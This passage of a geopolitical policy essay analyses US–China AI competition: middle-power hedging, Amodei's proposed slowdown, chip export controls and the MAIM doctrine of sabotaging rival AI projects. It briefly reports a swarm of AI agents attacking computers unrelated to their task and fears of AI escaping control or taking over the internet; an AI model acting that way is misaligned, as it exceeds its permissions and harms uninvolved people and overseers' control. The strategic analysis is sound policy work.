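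The RAND model of two racing countries helps show when each outcome is likely. In the earlier example, coming first was worth 100 and coming second 40, and accelerating alone raised a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, for a gain of 12. Suppose the shared cost of acceleration is 10, so each leading country prefers to race. The effect of the middle powers then depends on how they change the value of coming first.

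| What the middle powers do | Value of coming first | Gain from accelerating alone | Result if the shared cost is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 12 | Each leader races |
| They can manage without the winner's AI | 80 | 8 | Each leader holds back if it expects the other to |
| They wait to join whoever wins | 120 | 16 | Each leader has a stronger reason to race |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show a difference between two kinds of behaviour that are both called hedging. A country that can keep its hospitals, factories and ministries running on its own systems gives a leader less to win, while one that advertises its willingness to change sides gives rivals more reason to compete for it. The Gulf states may be an example of the second, since American companies have competed hard to build data centres there, and Iran treated two of them as targets in March 2026.

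The risk from a hedge also depends on how much computing power or control over chip supply the state has. A middle power with 1% of the leaders' computing power can hardly threaten either of them, however it uses its data centres. But moving ASML's chipmaking machines or TSMC's chips from one side to the other could change who is ahead, so a hedge that would be harmless in Canada could be destabilising in the Netherlands or Taiwan.

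### Latency and the four tests

| Measure | Does it help if the fear is true? | What does it cost if the fear is false? | Can the rival see that it is defensive? | Does it give anyone a reason to act sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres, power and engineers | Yes for running AI, only partly for building a leading model | Little, if businesses use them | Usually, while they are small and serve many customers | Little, unless the state gathers them into one project |
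| Saved models and a fallback developer | Yes against a cut-off, much less against a rival with better AI | Little for the models, more for a subsidised developer | Yes | Almost none |
| Contracts for access to leading models | Yes, unless the supplier's government forbids it | Some loss of choice | Mostly, though the other superpower may see a country taking sides | Little |
| Control of a scarce supply | Yes, until somebody replaces it | Little, since it is profitable | Only partly, since its owner can use it for coercion | Customers have reason to develop a substitute |
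| A leading model built by allies | Yes, if it catches up | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Hardly, since it looks like another race for superintelligence | The leaders may cut off chips before it is finished |

Nearly every middle power could justify saving copies of several good open models, testing them for use in essential services, and keeping enough chips and staff at home to run them. This costs little, threatens nobody and protects against an embargo by either superpower. Contracts for access to the best models are worth adding, since the saved models will be less capable. Larger data centres make sense where businesses would use them anyway, and a government can reassure other states by publishing the centres' size and keeping them open to ordinary customers.

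An allied project to build a leading model would need much stronger evidence to justify it. Its members would have to believe that second-best AI would leave them at a rival's mercy, that they could catch up, and that the United States would sell them the chips. If they were right, the project would go beyond keeping an option open and make them a third competitor in the race, with the same reasons to hurry and the same dangers if they lost control of their AI.

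## Staying ahead and denying the rival technology

The country that leads in AI can hedge in a way that latecomers can't, by using its lead as spare time. If a rival needs seven months to match the leader's models, the leader can use some of those months to test them or negotiate. Export controls can lengthen the lead by keeping chips and chipmaking machines from the rival, but the rival may see them as an attempt to hold it back permanently.

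### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for using the American lead this way in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to slow down because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

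In Amodei's plan, developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with China. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

But he also thinks American companies can't safely slow down by more than their lead over China. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants Washington to refuse to sell China advanced chips, act against smuggling and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. He expects these measures to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

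Amodei wants a bigger lead because a leader that slows down can gain only as much time as it is ahead before its rival catches up. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and halves its pace while the rival continues at full speed. The rival draws level after 14 months, when the leader has made progress that would normally take seven, so the slowdown has gained seven months. A complete halt would gain the same amount. China's current lag of six to eight months is therefore too short to provide the year or two he wants. Anthropic has said that the United States and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls.

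The existing lead might provide more time than this, because Chinese developers depend on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't distill American models, buy the same training data later at lower prices or pick up ideas that American companies have already tested. If American companies halved their pace and China, with fewer new models to copy, dropped to three-quarters of its own, the seven-month lead would last 28 months and provide 14 extra months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would probably lose part of its lead in a slowdown, but not all of it.

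### Whether leaders spend a lead on caution

A government with a lead may decide to keep it. Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough, and warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but it wanted to keep its bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union refused. By the time the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, the United States had well over 100. American officials had time to propose a deal, but their lead didn't make Moscow trust it. In AI, Anthropic used its lead for caution when it held Mythos back from general sale, but that delayed the sale of one model by about two months, while AI research as a whole was speeding up.

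Other critics distrust Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects instead that the plan would help China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

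Chinese commentators objected most to the plan's treatment of China. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) relays an interview from China's state-run Global Times with the technology analyst Xiang Ligang, who finds it contradictory to say that pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that a large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, which is the preventive motive that Fearon described. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a game model in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. The laggard stops once it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting its chip supply doesn't make it stop. This suggests that Amodei would be wrong to reply, as he might, that Beijing will negotiate more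 seriously from behind.

These objections would be weaker if both halves of the plan took effect together, so that China lost chips but could also verify that American companies had slowed down. So far Washington has adopted only the chip controls. Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), but China has been subject to the controls for four years.

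### What American controls restrict

Export controls on advanced chips are preventive action without force, aimed at what China could do with the chips in a few years. When the Biden administration introduced the main rules in October 2022, it said it wanted to keep the chips out of China's weapons programmes and military supercomputers. It also wanted as large a lead as possible in the most important technologies.

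The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. The first rules covered advanced chips, the machines that make them and parts for supercomputers. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules a year later, and the bureau has changed its policy several times since then.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips, chipmaking machines and supercomputer parts going to China | Tighter |
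| October 2023 | Limits extended to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first ones | Tighter |
| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China | Tighter |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| November 2025 | A rule covering companies that blacklisted firms own suspended for a year | Looser |
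| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

Before January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licences to export chips like the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal but attached conditions. For example, a company could ship China no more than half as many units of a product as it shipped to American customers. According to Outlook India's figures, very few of the approved chips had arrived by July.

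The November rule addresses a large gap in the earlier rules, which let Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia that they couldn't import. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is tiny compared with what leading developers use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that data centres already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American and reports the purchase.

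### Chinese chips and Chinese computing power

Huawei's output is a good measure of how well China can replace American chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in H100s, a chip Nvidia first shipped in 2022, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

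Controls on chipmaking machines and memory explain much of this gap. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion even with very generous assumptions about Chinese factories.

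China has much more computing power than its own chips provide. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% coming from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

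Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power at the time, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards that fall just under the export limits, and they have rented chips abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

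Enforcement can close such gaps. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

### How much delay the controls have bought

A large advantage in chips gives a much smaller lead in models, because each improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last. The Institute for Progress calculates that America's 16-fold advantage should by itself put China about 13 months behind. That advantage is four doublings, so if each adds the same amount of time, each adds a little over three months. The table uses this rule to compare the present controls with looser and stricter ones.

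| Situation | American advantage in computing power | China's lag from computing power alone |
|---|---|---|
| No controls, with Chinese companies spending a ninth as much as American ones | 9-fold | About 10 months |
| The controls as they have worked so far | 16-fold | 13 months |
| No exports and no smuggling | 21-fold to 49-fold | 14 to 18 months |

The first row uses the ratio between Alibaba's planned spending and the average for its American counterparts. The last row uses the Institute for Progress's estimate for chips made in 2026, so China's total computing power would take years to reach that ratio. On these figures, the controls have added about three months to China's lag. The real effect may be larger, because Chinese companies would probably spend more if they could buy the best chips.

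Distillation then recovers about half of the 13 months. Even if the controls worked perfectly, Chinese models would therefore trail by only seven to nine months unless American companies also stopped the distillation. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for depends on both effective controls and an end to distillation.

The rule also gives a rough idea of what the November limits could achieve. The Institute for Progress had expected China to have the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s in rented chips by the end of 2027. Without them, China's forecast total would fall from 8.8 million to 6 million, which would set Chinese models back by a little under two months. Ahmed reports that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips to use, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. These reports came within weeks of the limits, so they can't show whether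 Chinese companies will find another way round them.

### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

The strongest argument against the controls is that they built up the Chinese chip industry. Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them, so Huawei had less money to reinvest and fewer customers pushing it to improve. Now DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips, and Huawei has brought forward a new training chip by nine months, to early 2027. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if they made nothing else. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, wanted to sell China more chips to keep its developers using American technology, which would also have been good for Nvidia.

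Supporters of the controls can answer that processors are of little use without fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, when Nvidia will also get far more computing power from each gigabyte. Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency long before 2022, and created a national chip investment fund in 2014. When Washington agreed to sell H200s in 2026, Beijing told its companies to hold off buying them in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. The Institute for Progress concludes that American sales would add to China's computing power without slowing its chip industry.

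Beijing's refusal also supports the critics, because Chinese leaders had learned from years of American controls how dangerous it was to depend on American suppliers. Selling chips again may not change their minds. The controls probably sped up China's switch to domestic suppliers, even if they didn't start it.

Whether chip export controls are a mistake depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives before 2030, China will have much less computing power than it could have bought without the controls. If it arrives in 2040, the United States may have gained a few months in the 2020s but then have to face a rival whose chip supply it can no longer restrict. A government should therefore be more willing to use these controls if it expects advanced AI soon, and should expect them to become less effective each year.

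### What CoCom achieved

The United States ran a similar policy for most of the Cold War. In 1949 it joined with European allies to create the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which Japan later joined, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. The members kept lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and precision machine tools. All members had to agree to any exception, but each country enforced the rules itself.

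Much Western technology still reached the Soviet Union. In 1981 and 1982 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents revealing a huge Soviet effort to steal and secretly buy it. Between 1982 and 1984 Japan's Toshiba Machine used false export papers to ship a Leningrad shipyard large milling machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. Norway's Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The Soviet navy had begun making its submarines quieter before the machines arrived, so the sale explains only part of the improvement.

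The CIA estimated in 1985 that the West led the Soviet Union in microelectronics by four to six years, down from 10 to 12 in the mid-1970s. Nobody can say how much of that lead came from CoCom. Soviet planning also made it hard to turn good research into reliable mass production, and the decision in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers kept Soviet designers behind IBM. US export controls also cost the American economy an estimated $9 billion in 1985, according to a 1987 study by the American National Academy of Sciences.

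CoCom suggests that leaky export controls can still help delay a rival by several years, especially one that is bad at manufacturing. China is much better at manufacturing than the Soviet Union was, and it sells goods that the West needs. CoCom also closed in 1994, so Washington now has to negotiate separately with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking machines. But only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced of these machines, so they are easier to control than Soviet-era machine tools were. For someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, the delay also only needs to last until then.

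### China's counter-controls

China has answered with controls of its own. At the end of September 2025, Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, Beijing announced rare-earth rules so broad that they covered some foreign-made products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, both governments suspended their new measures for a year, which showed that Beijing could make Washington suspend a control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) confirmed the American suspension.

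This threat may have restrained American policy since. In September 2026 NDTV reported that the administration had avoided imposing sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation and taking tougher action against smuggling in South-East Asia. It described the main difficulty as holding China back without provoking new limits on rare earths, which are used in precision missiles and drones. American data centres also use many Chinese parts. Washington still tightened the rental rules two months later, so the threat does not prevent every new restriction. American reserves of rare earths would weaken it.

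In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. For now the draft threatens American AI less than the rare-earth rules do, because Chinese models trail American ones. It could matter more to a middle power that plans to run the next Chinese model in its own data centres.

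### The tests applied to leads and controls

| Measure | Does it help if the fear is true? | What does it cost if the fear is false? | Can the rival see that it is defensive? | Does it give anyone a reason to act sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending an existing lead on safety | Yes, especially against loss of control | Slower progress and some lost sales | Yes, if outsiders can check it | The rival may sprint to catch up |
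| Racing to widen the lead | Only if the leader keeps control of its AI | Less safety work and a faster race | No | The rival may race or attack before it falls too far behind |
| Limits on chipmaking machines | Yes, for several years | Lost sales and a stronger Chinese machine industry | Hardly | Buyers stock up before each deadline |
| Limits on chip sales and rentals | Somewhat, by delaying models for a few months | Lost sales, angry partners and retaliation | Hardly | Smugglers and buyers hurry, and the rival may see a closing window |

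Limits on chipmaking machines are the easiest of these controls to justify. They have delayed Chinese chips by years, inspectors can track large machines more easily than small chips, and few customers outside the chip industry notice the limits. Limits on chip sales and rentals need stronger evidence that advanced AI is near, since they gain only months and affect companies in many countries. Neither kind is purely defensive, because both protect the United States by weakening China. Washington can partly answer Xiang's complaint if it uses the time gained for safety work that outsiders can check, but not if it uses that time to race further ahead.

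### Whether controls make Taiwan a more tempting target

Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. Beijing's claim to the island is much older than the chip industry, and a war would do China enormous damage whatever happened to the factories. But export controls on chips could slightly change Beijing's calculation about going to war, in different directions depending on whether it hoped to capture the factories or stop them working.

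Limits on chipmaking machines make TSMC's factories less valuable to capture. The factories need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and constant help from suppliers. An invader would lose access to all of this at once, and skilled staff might flee. Even undamaged factories would probably stop making advanced chips within weeks or months.

Limits on chip sales to China mean that it would lose less if TSMC's factories stopped production. When Chinese and American companies could both buy TSMC's best chips, a war that stopped production would have hurt both countries. The better the controls work, the more the loss would fall on the United States and its allies. In 2026 Nvidia is making about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei. If TSMC stopped, Nvidia would lose most of its output, except what new factories in Arizona could replace. SMIC could keep making Huawei's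 chips for as long as its machines and materials lasted.

If the Chinese government believed the United States was close to a decisive lead, it might therefore see some advantage in a blockade of Taiwan. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that warns of this danger. China would still have a lot to lose, since about two-thirds of its computing power in 2027 would come from American-designed chips, most of them made in Taiwan. If China could no longer smuggle or rent these chips, it would have less to lose. Washington could make a blockade less attractive by having a larger share of advanced chips made outside Taiwan, although many Taiwanese fear that the United States would then be less willing to defend them.

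## Threatening to sabotage or attack a rival's AI projects

Export controls take years to work, so a government that thought a rival was months from superintelligence might want to stop the project directly, or at least threaten to. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in March 2025, built the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) around this threat. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD).

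### How MAIM is meant to work

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. It could use the system to overpower China, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including China. Hendrycks and colleagues think Chinese leaders would see a threat to their survival either way and would disable the project instead of waiting. American leaders could foresee this, so they would not try to race ahead, and Chinese leaders would hold back for the same reason.

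The argument works only if sabotage is feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja say in their September 2025 reply to critics that it is, because most AI companies have lax security and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

An attacker would start with spying and then covertly disrupt the rival's training runs. If that failed, it would move on to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Each step would show how seriously the attacker took the danger and give the rival a chance to back down.

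Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep these threats under control through inspections and talks about which AI work would provoke each side. They also want developers to build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid fortifying them so heavily that a rival would see this as a bid for dominance.

Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that this proposal combines a prediction with a recommendation. The prediction is that great powers will sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. The recommendation is that they make this mutual vulnerability as stable as they can, because the alternatives are worse.

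Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but the public evidence for this is thin. In Root's model, sabotage is each country's dominant strategy in a single round, but Mazarr observed in February 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking this way. AI has since taken on more AI research, and nobody has reported a foreign government sabotaging an American project in response, though successful covert sabotage might never become public.

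### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

Neither side gained by attacking under mutual assured destruction (MAD), because neither could disarm the other. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) instead requires each state to be able to stop its rival's AI project, and a state that fails to act in time may lose its chance.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made mutual assured destruction (MAD) effective and find that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) lacks most of them. The table shows their comparison.

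| Feature | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | A nuclear attack | Some level of AI progress that nobody has defined |
| Warning | Radar and satellites show missiles coming | Data centres are visible, but what their AI can do is not |
| Attribution | Usually obvious | Often uncertain, especially after a cyberattack |
| Ability to respond | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Unknown, since advanced AI may defeat the response |
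| Effect of the response | Near-certain devastation | Unknown, since developers can rebuild or move their work |
| Control | Weapons do nothing until someone launches them | An AI system might escape human control |
| Shared understanding | Leaders on both sides know the rules | Few leaders have accepted any such rules |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with MAD was meant only to help explain the idea. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a state would disrupt a project when it became threatening, without waiting for an attack. They say it doesn't depend on attribution either, since a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say it would need to last only some years, until states could reach a verifiable agreement.

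This answers the criticisms about retaliation, but it also shows why MAIM is more dangerous than MAD. A government that doubts a missile warning can wait, because its submarines will still be able to retaliate later, but if it doubts a report about a rival's AI, it might have to attack before it can check. Mazarr therefore thinks MAIM reverses MAD's logic, because nuclear peace depended on leaders knowing that a first strike was futile, while MAIM depends on their being ready to launch one.

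### Where the red line would be

Wildeford and Delaney worry that a state could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. For example, it might enlarge a data centre slightly, then automate a little more of its research.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. They add that a vague line can still deter rivals. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threat by shutting down the American power grid.

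But everyone would notice a national blackout, while outsiders might not notice a company automating its research. The danger could also grow a great deal before research was fully automated. In the earlier example, research went five times as fast when AI did 80% of the work, and it would go 20 times as fast at 95%. A state that waited for full automation before acting could therefore wait too long. If it drew the line at 80% instead, it would have to measure AI's share of the work, which even the company might find hard to do.

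### Whether a nuclear power would carry out the threat

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr at RAND made an early case against MAIM. As Mazarr summarises it, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that even a cyberattack on American AI might provoke a nuclear response, and that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

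Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, so sabotaging its project is self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view as they recognise the danger, just as governments came to accept MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they would not need a new doctrine to begin sabotage.

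The reply makes covert sabotage more believable, but it makes the threat to bomb a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia only slightly more so. It could also be dangerous if governments accepted it. American and Chinese companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, so each government could call the other's AI industry an act of aggression.

Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far, but covert sabotage will not warn the rival's government if engineers mistake it for a software fault. An attacker hides its role to escape punishment, and Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues identifies such deniable attacks as especially hard to deter by threatening retaliation.

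Even a believable threat might not deter a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or a rival destroys it, so it might as well keep going. Suppose building superintelligence first is worth 100 to a state and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping the project and does no other harm, continuing is still worth 10 on average.

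*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by imposing a penalty on it. In the example, a state whose project is sabotaged ends up no worse off than if it had given up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states should threaten only the riskiest kinds of development, so that a rival has a safer way to continue. If a slower programme that nobody attacks is worth 30, the state will choose it over a race worth 10. But if sabotage has only a 50% chance of success, racing is worth 50 and the threat fails again. MAIM therefore needs both effective sabotage and a permitted alternative that the rival finds attractive.

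### Whether an attack would stop the project

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would be effective enough. A developer could rebuild a damaged data centre, move training to another one or learn to train across many sites. A government determined to win might also put its computers underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state could protect its project, but they say this would take so much time and money that the state would fall behind. A state that fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate would also confirm its rivals' suspicions, and they could then justify stronger measures.

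Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana has roughly 471,000 processors. If these are comparable to Nvidia's H100s, Nvidia makes that much computing power in about a week in 2026, by a rough estimate. Installing replacement chips in a building with enough electricity would take far longer, but the developer might be able to use other data centres in the meantime, so an attacker might have to destroy those too.

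The Institute for Progress's estimates imply that halving a country's AI computing power would set its models back by a little over three months. On that basis, an attacker would have to destroy more than 70% of that computing power to cause a six-month delay. The delay might be longer if the attacker hit the few sites best suited to training a leading model, or shorter if the developer already had the methods it needed and could manage with fewer chips. But a single strike on one building would carry a large risk and probably gain the attacker very little time.

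Stealing the model might work better for a state that is behind but has enough chips to run it. Theft narrows the gap without destroying anything, and Wildeford and Delaney note that China could very likely steal an American model.

### Whether there would be time

MIRI's David Abecassis fears that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years of warning, and reply that states could agree on an earlier red line if the recursion turned out to be faster.

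Suppose a government needs three months to confirm a report, choose a response and carry it out. If the recursion takes a year, the government can watch it for nine months before starting this process, but if it takes two months, the government has to start a month before the recursion begins. Setting the red line earlier gives the government more time, but it means responding while the project still looks like ordinary research.

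Arnold's worry about poor visibility is most serious in the second case. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also think a state could block an attack once it reached superintelligence, so its rival would be tempted to act early on weak evidence. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the race itself creates this danger, a doctrine can affect how a government prepares. Officials who have practised sabotage, chosen targets and publicly promised to act would find it harder to stay calm after an ambiguous report.

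### One set of odds

Delaney reduces the case for MAIM to three claims and estimates how likely each is. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it then carries out such attacks, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war.

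Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as a prediction. Delaney doesn't calculate the chances of the other outcomes, but they follow from the same estimates.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 0.3 | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
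| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

If these guesses are right, a dangerous confrontation is two-thirds as likely as the threat succeeding. Not every confrontation would become a war, but a one-in-six chance of the United States defying a Chinese attack is alarming for a plan meant to keep the peace.

The estimates are one analyst's judgement. MAIM's chance of success would rise to 39% if each were ten percentage points higher, and fall to 15% if each were ten points lower. Delaney is unsure about the first claim partly because many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, American progress could surprise them before they considered an attack. He would put the odds of an attack higher if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, since a strike on American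 data centres would then seem less extraordinary. Russia might also have more reason than China to attack because it can't compete in AI.

### When leaders are most likely to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) draw on the history and theory of preventive war and conclude that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. Clark (2025) describes the four variables of their framework in *Import AI 430*. The table shows which beliefs about AI would push each variable towards war or peace.

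| Variable | Attack is more likely if leaders believe that | Attack is less likely if leaders believe that |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | AGI will bring a sudden, decisive and lasting advantage | AI will spread slowly and they can catch up |
| How well an attack would work | The rival depends on a few vulnerable sites | The rival's data centres are dispersed, hardened and duplicated |
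| What an attack would cost | They can keep the fighting limited | The fighting could become a general war |
| Whether conflict is inevitable | The stronger rival will attack or make extreme demands | They can live with a stronger rival |

The case for attacking a rival's AI projects is mixed in late 2026. Leaders may believe that a large shift in power is coming, but Chinese models are only six to eight months behind American ones, and armies adopt new technology slowly. AI companies rely on large, visible data centres, but destroying one would gain little time. The strongest restraint is the harm a war could do, because both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash think the danger of an attack would be greatest if leaders believed that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, that force could prevent this, and that they could avoid a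 general war.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised version of the study, still finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A probable reason is that a state without AGI has to act on a forecast, using the forces it already has, while a state with AGI can see what it stands to lose and may have better weapons to protect it. The leader may therefore be more likely to attack than the laggard, although MAIM's supporters mostly discuss attacks by the laggard.

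MAIM can deter only if leaders believe that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, since otherwise they would have no reason to threaten war over it. But in Burdette and Demelash's framework, that belief also makes preventive attack more likely. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because a leader who understands how powerful AI might become could be more willing to use force. Keeping leaders ignorant is hardly safe either, but advisers can at least explain how doubtful a decisive lead is and how little an attack might achieve.

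Burdette and Demelash want states to disperse, harden and duplicate their data centres to make attacking them less worthwhile. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable so that nobody dares to race. Both could be right, because the case for protecting ordinary services doesn't extend to a superintelligence project whose owner might become bolder if it were protected.

### Data centres under fire

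Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that governments considered missile attacks on data centres unacceptable. That became less true in 2026. Egypt Independent reported that by August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, including an Iranian one. It describes physical attacks on data centres as unique to 2026. Russia had in fact hit a Ukrainian government data centre in 2022, but a state attack on a major commercial cloud company was new.

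Amazon had built its cloud service in the United Arab Emirates around three sites so that customers could keep operating if one failed. On 1 March, Iranian drones knocked out two of them. The Tom's Hardware article *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes disrupted several large Emirati banks, a delivery company and payment firms. The drones damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

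Another Iranian attack damaged a second Amazon site in Bahrain in April, and in July Iran said it had destroyed the company's main data hub there with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). Some customers permanently lost their data (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

More than six months after the first attack, Amazon had restored just five computing services at its Abu Dhabi facility and five in Bahrain, with over 130 still disrupted at each, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. A successful attack can therefore disable a data centre for much longer than the week it takes Nvidia to make an equivalent number of chips.

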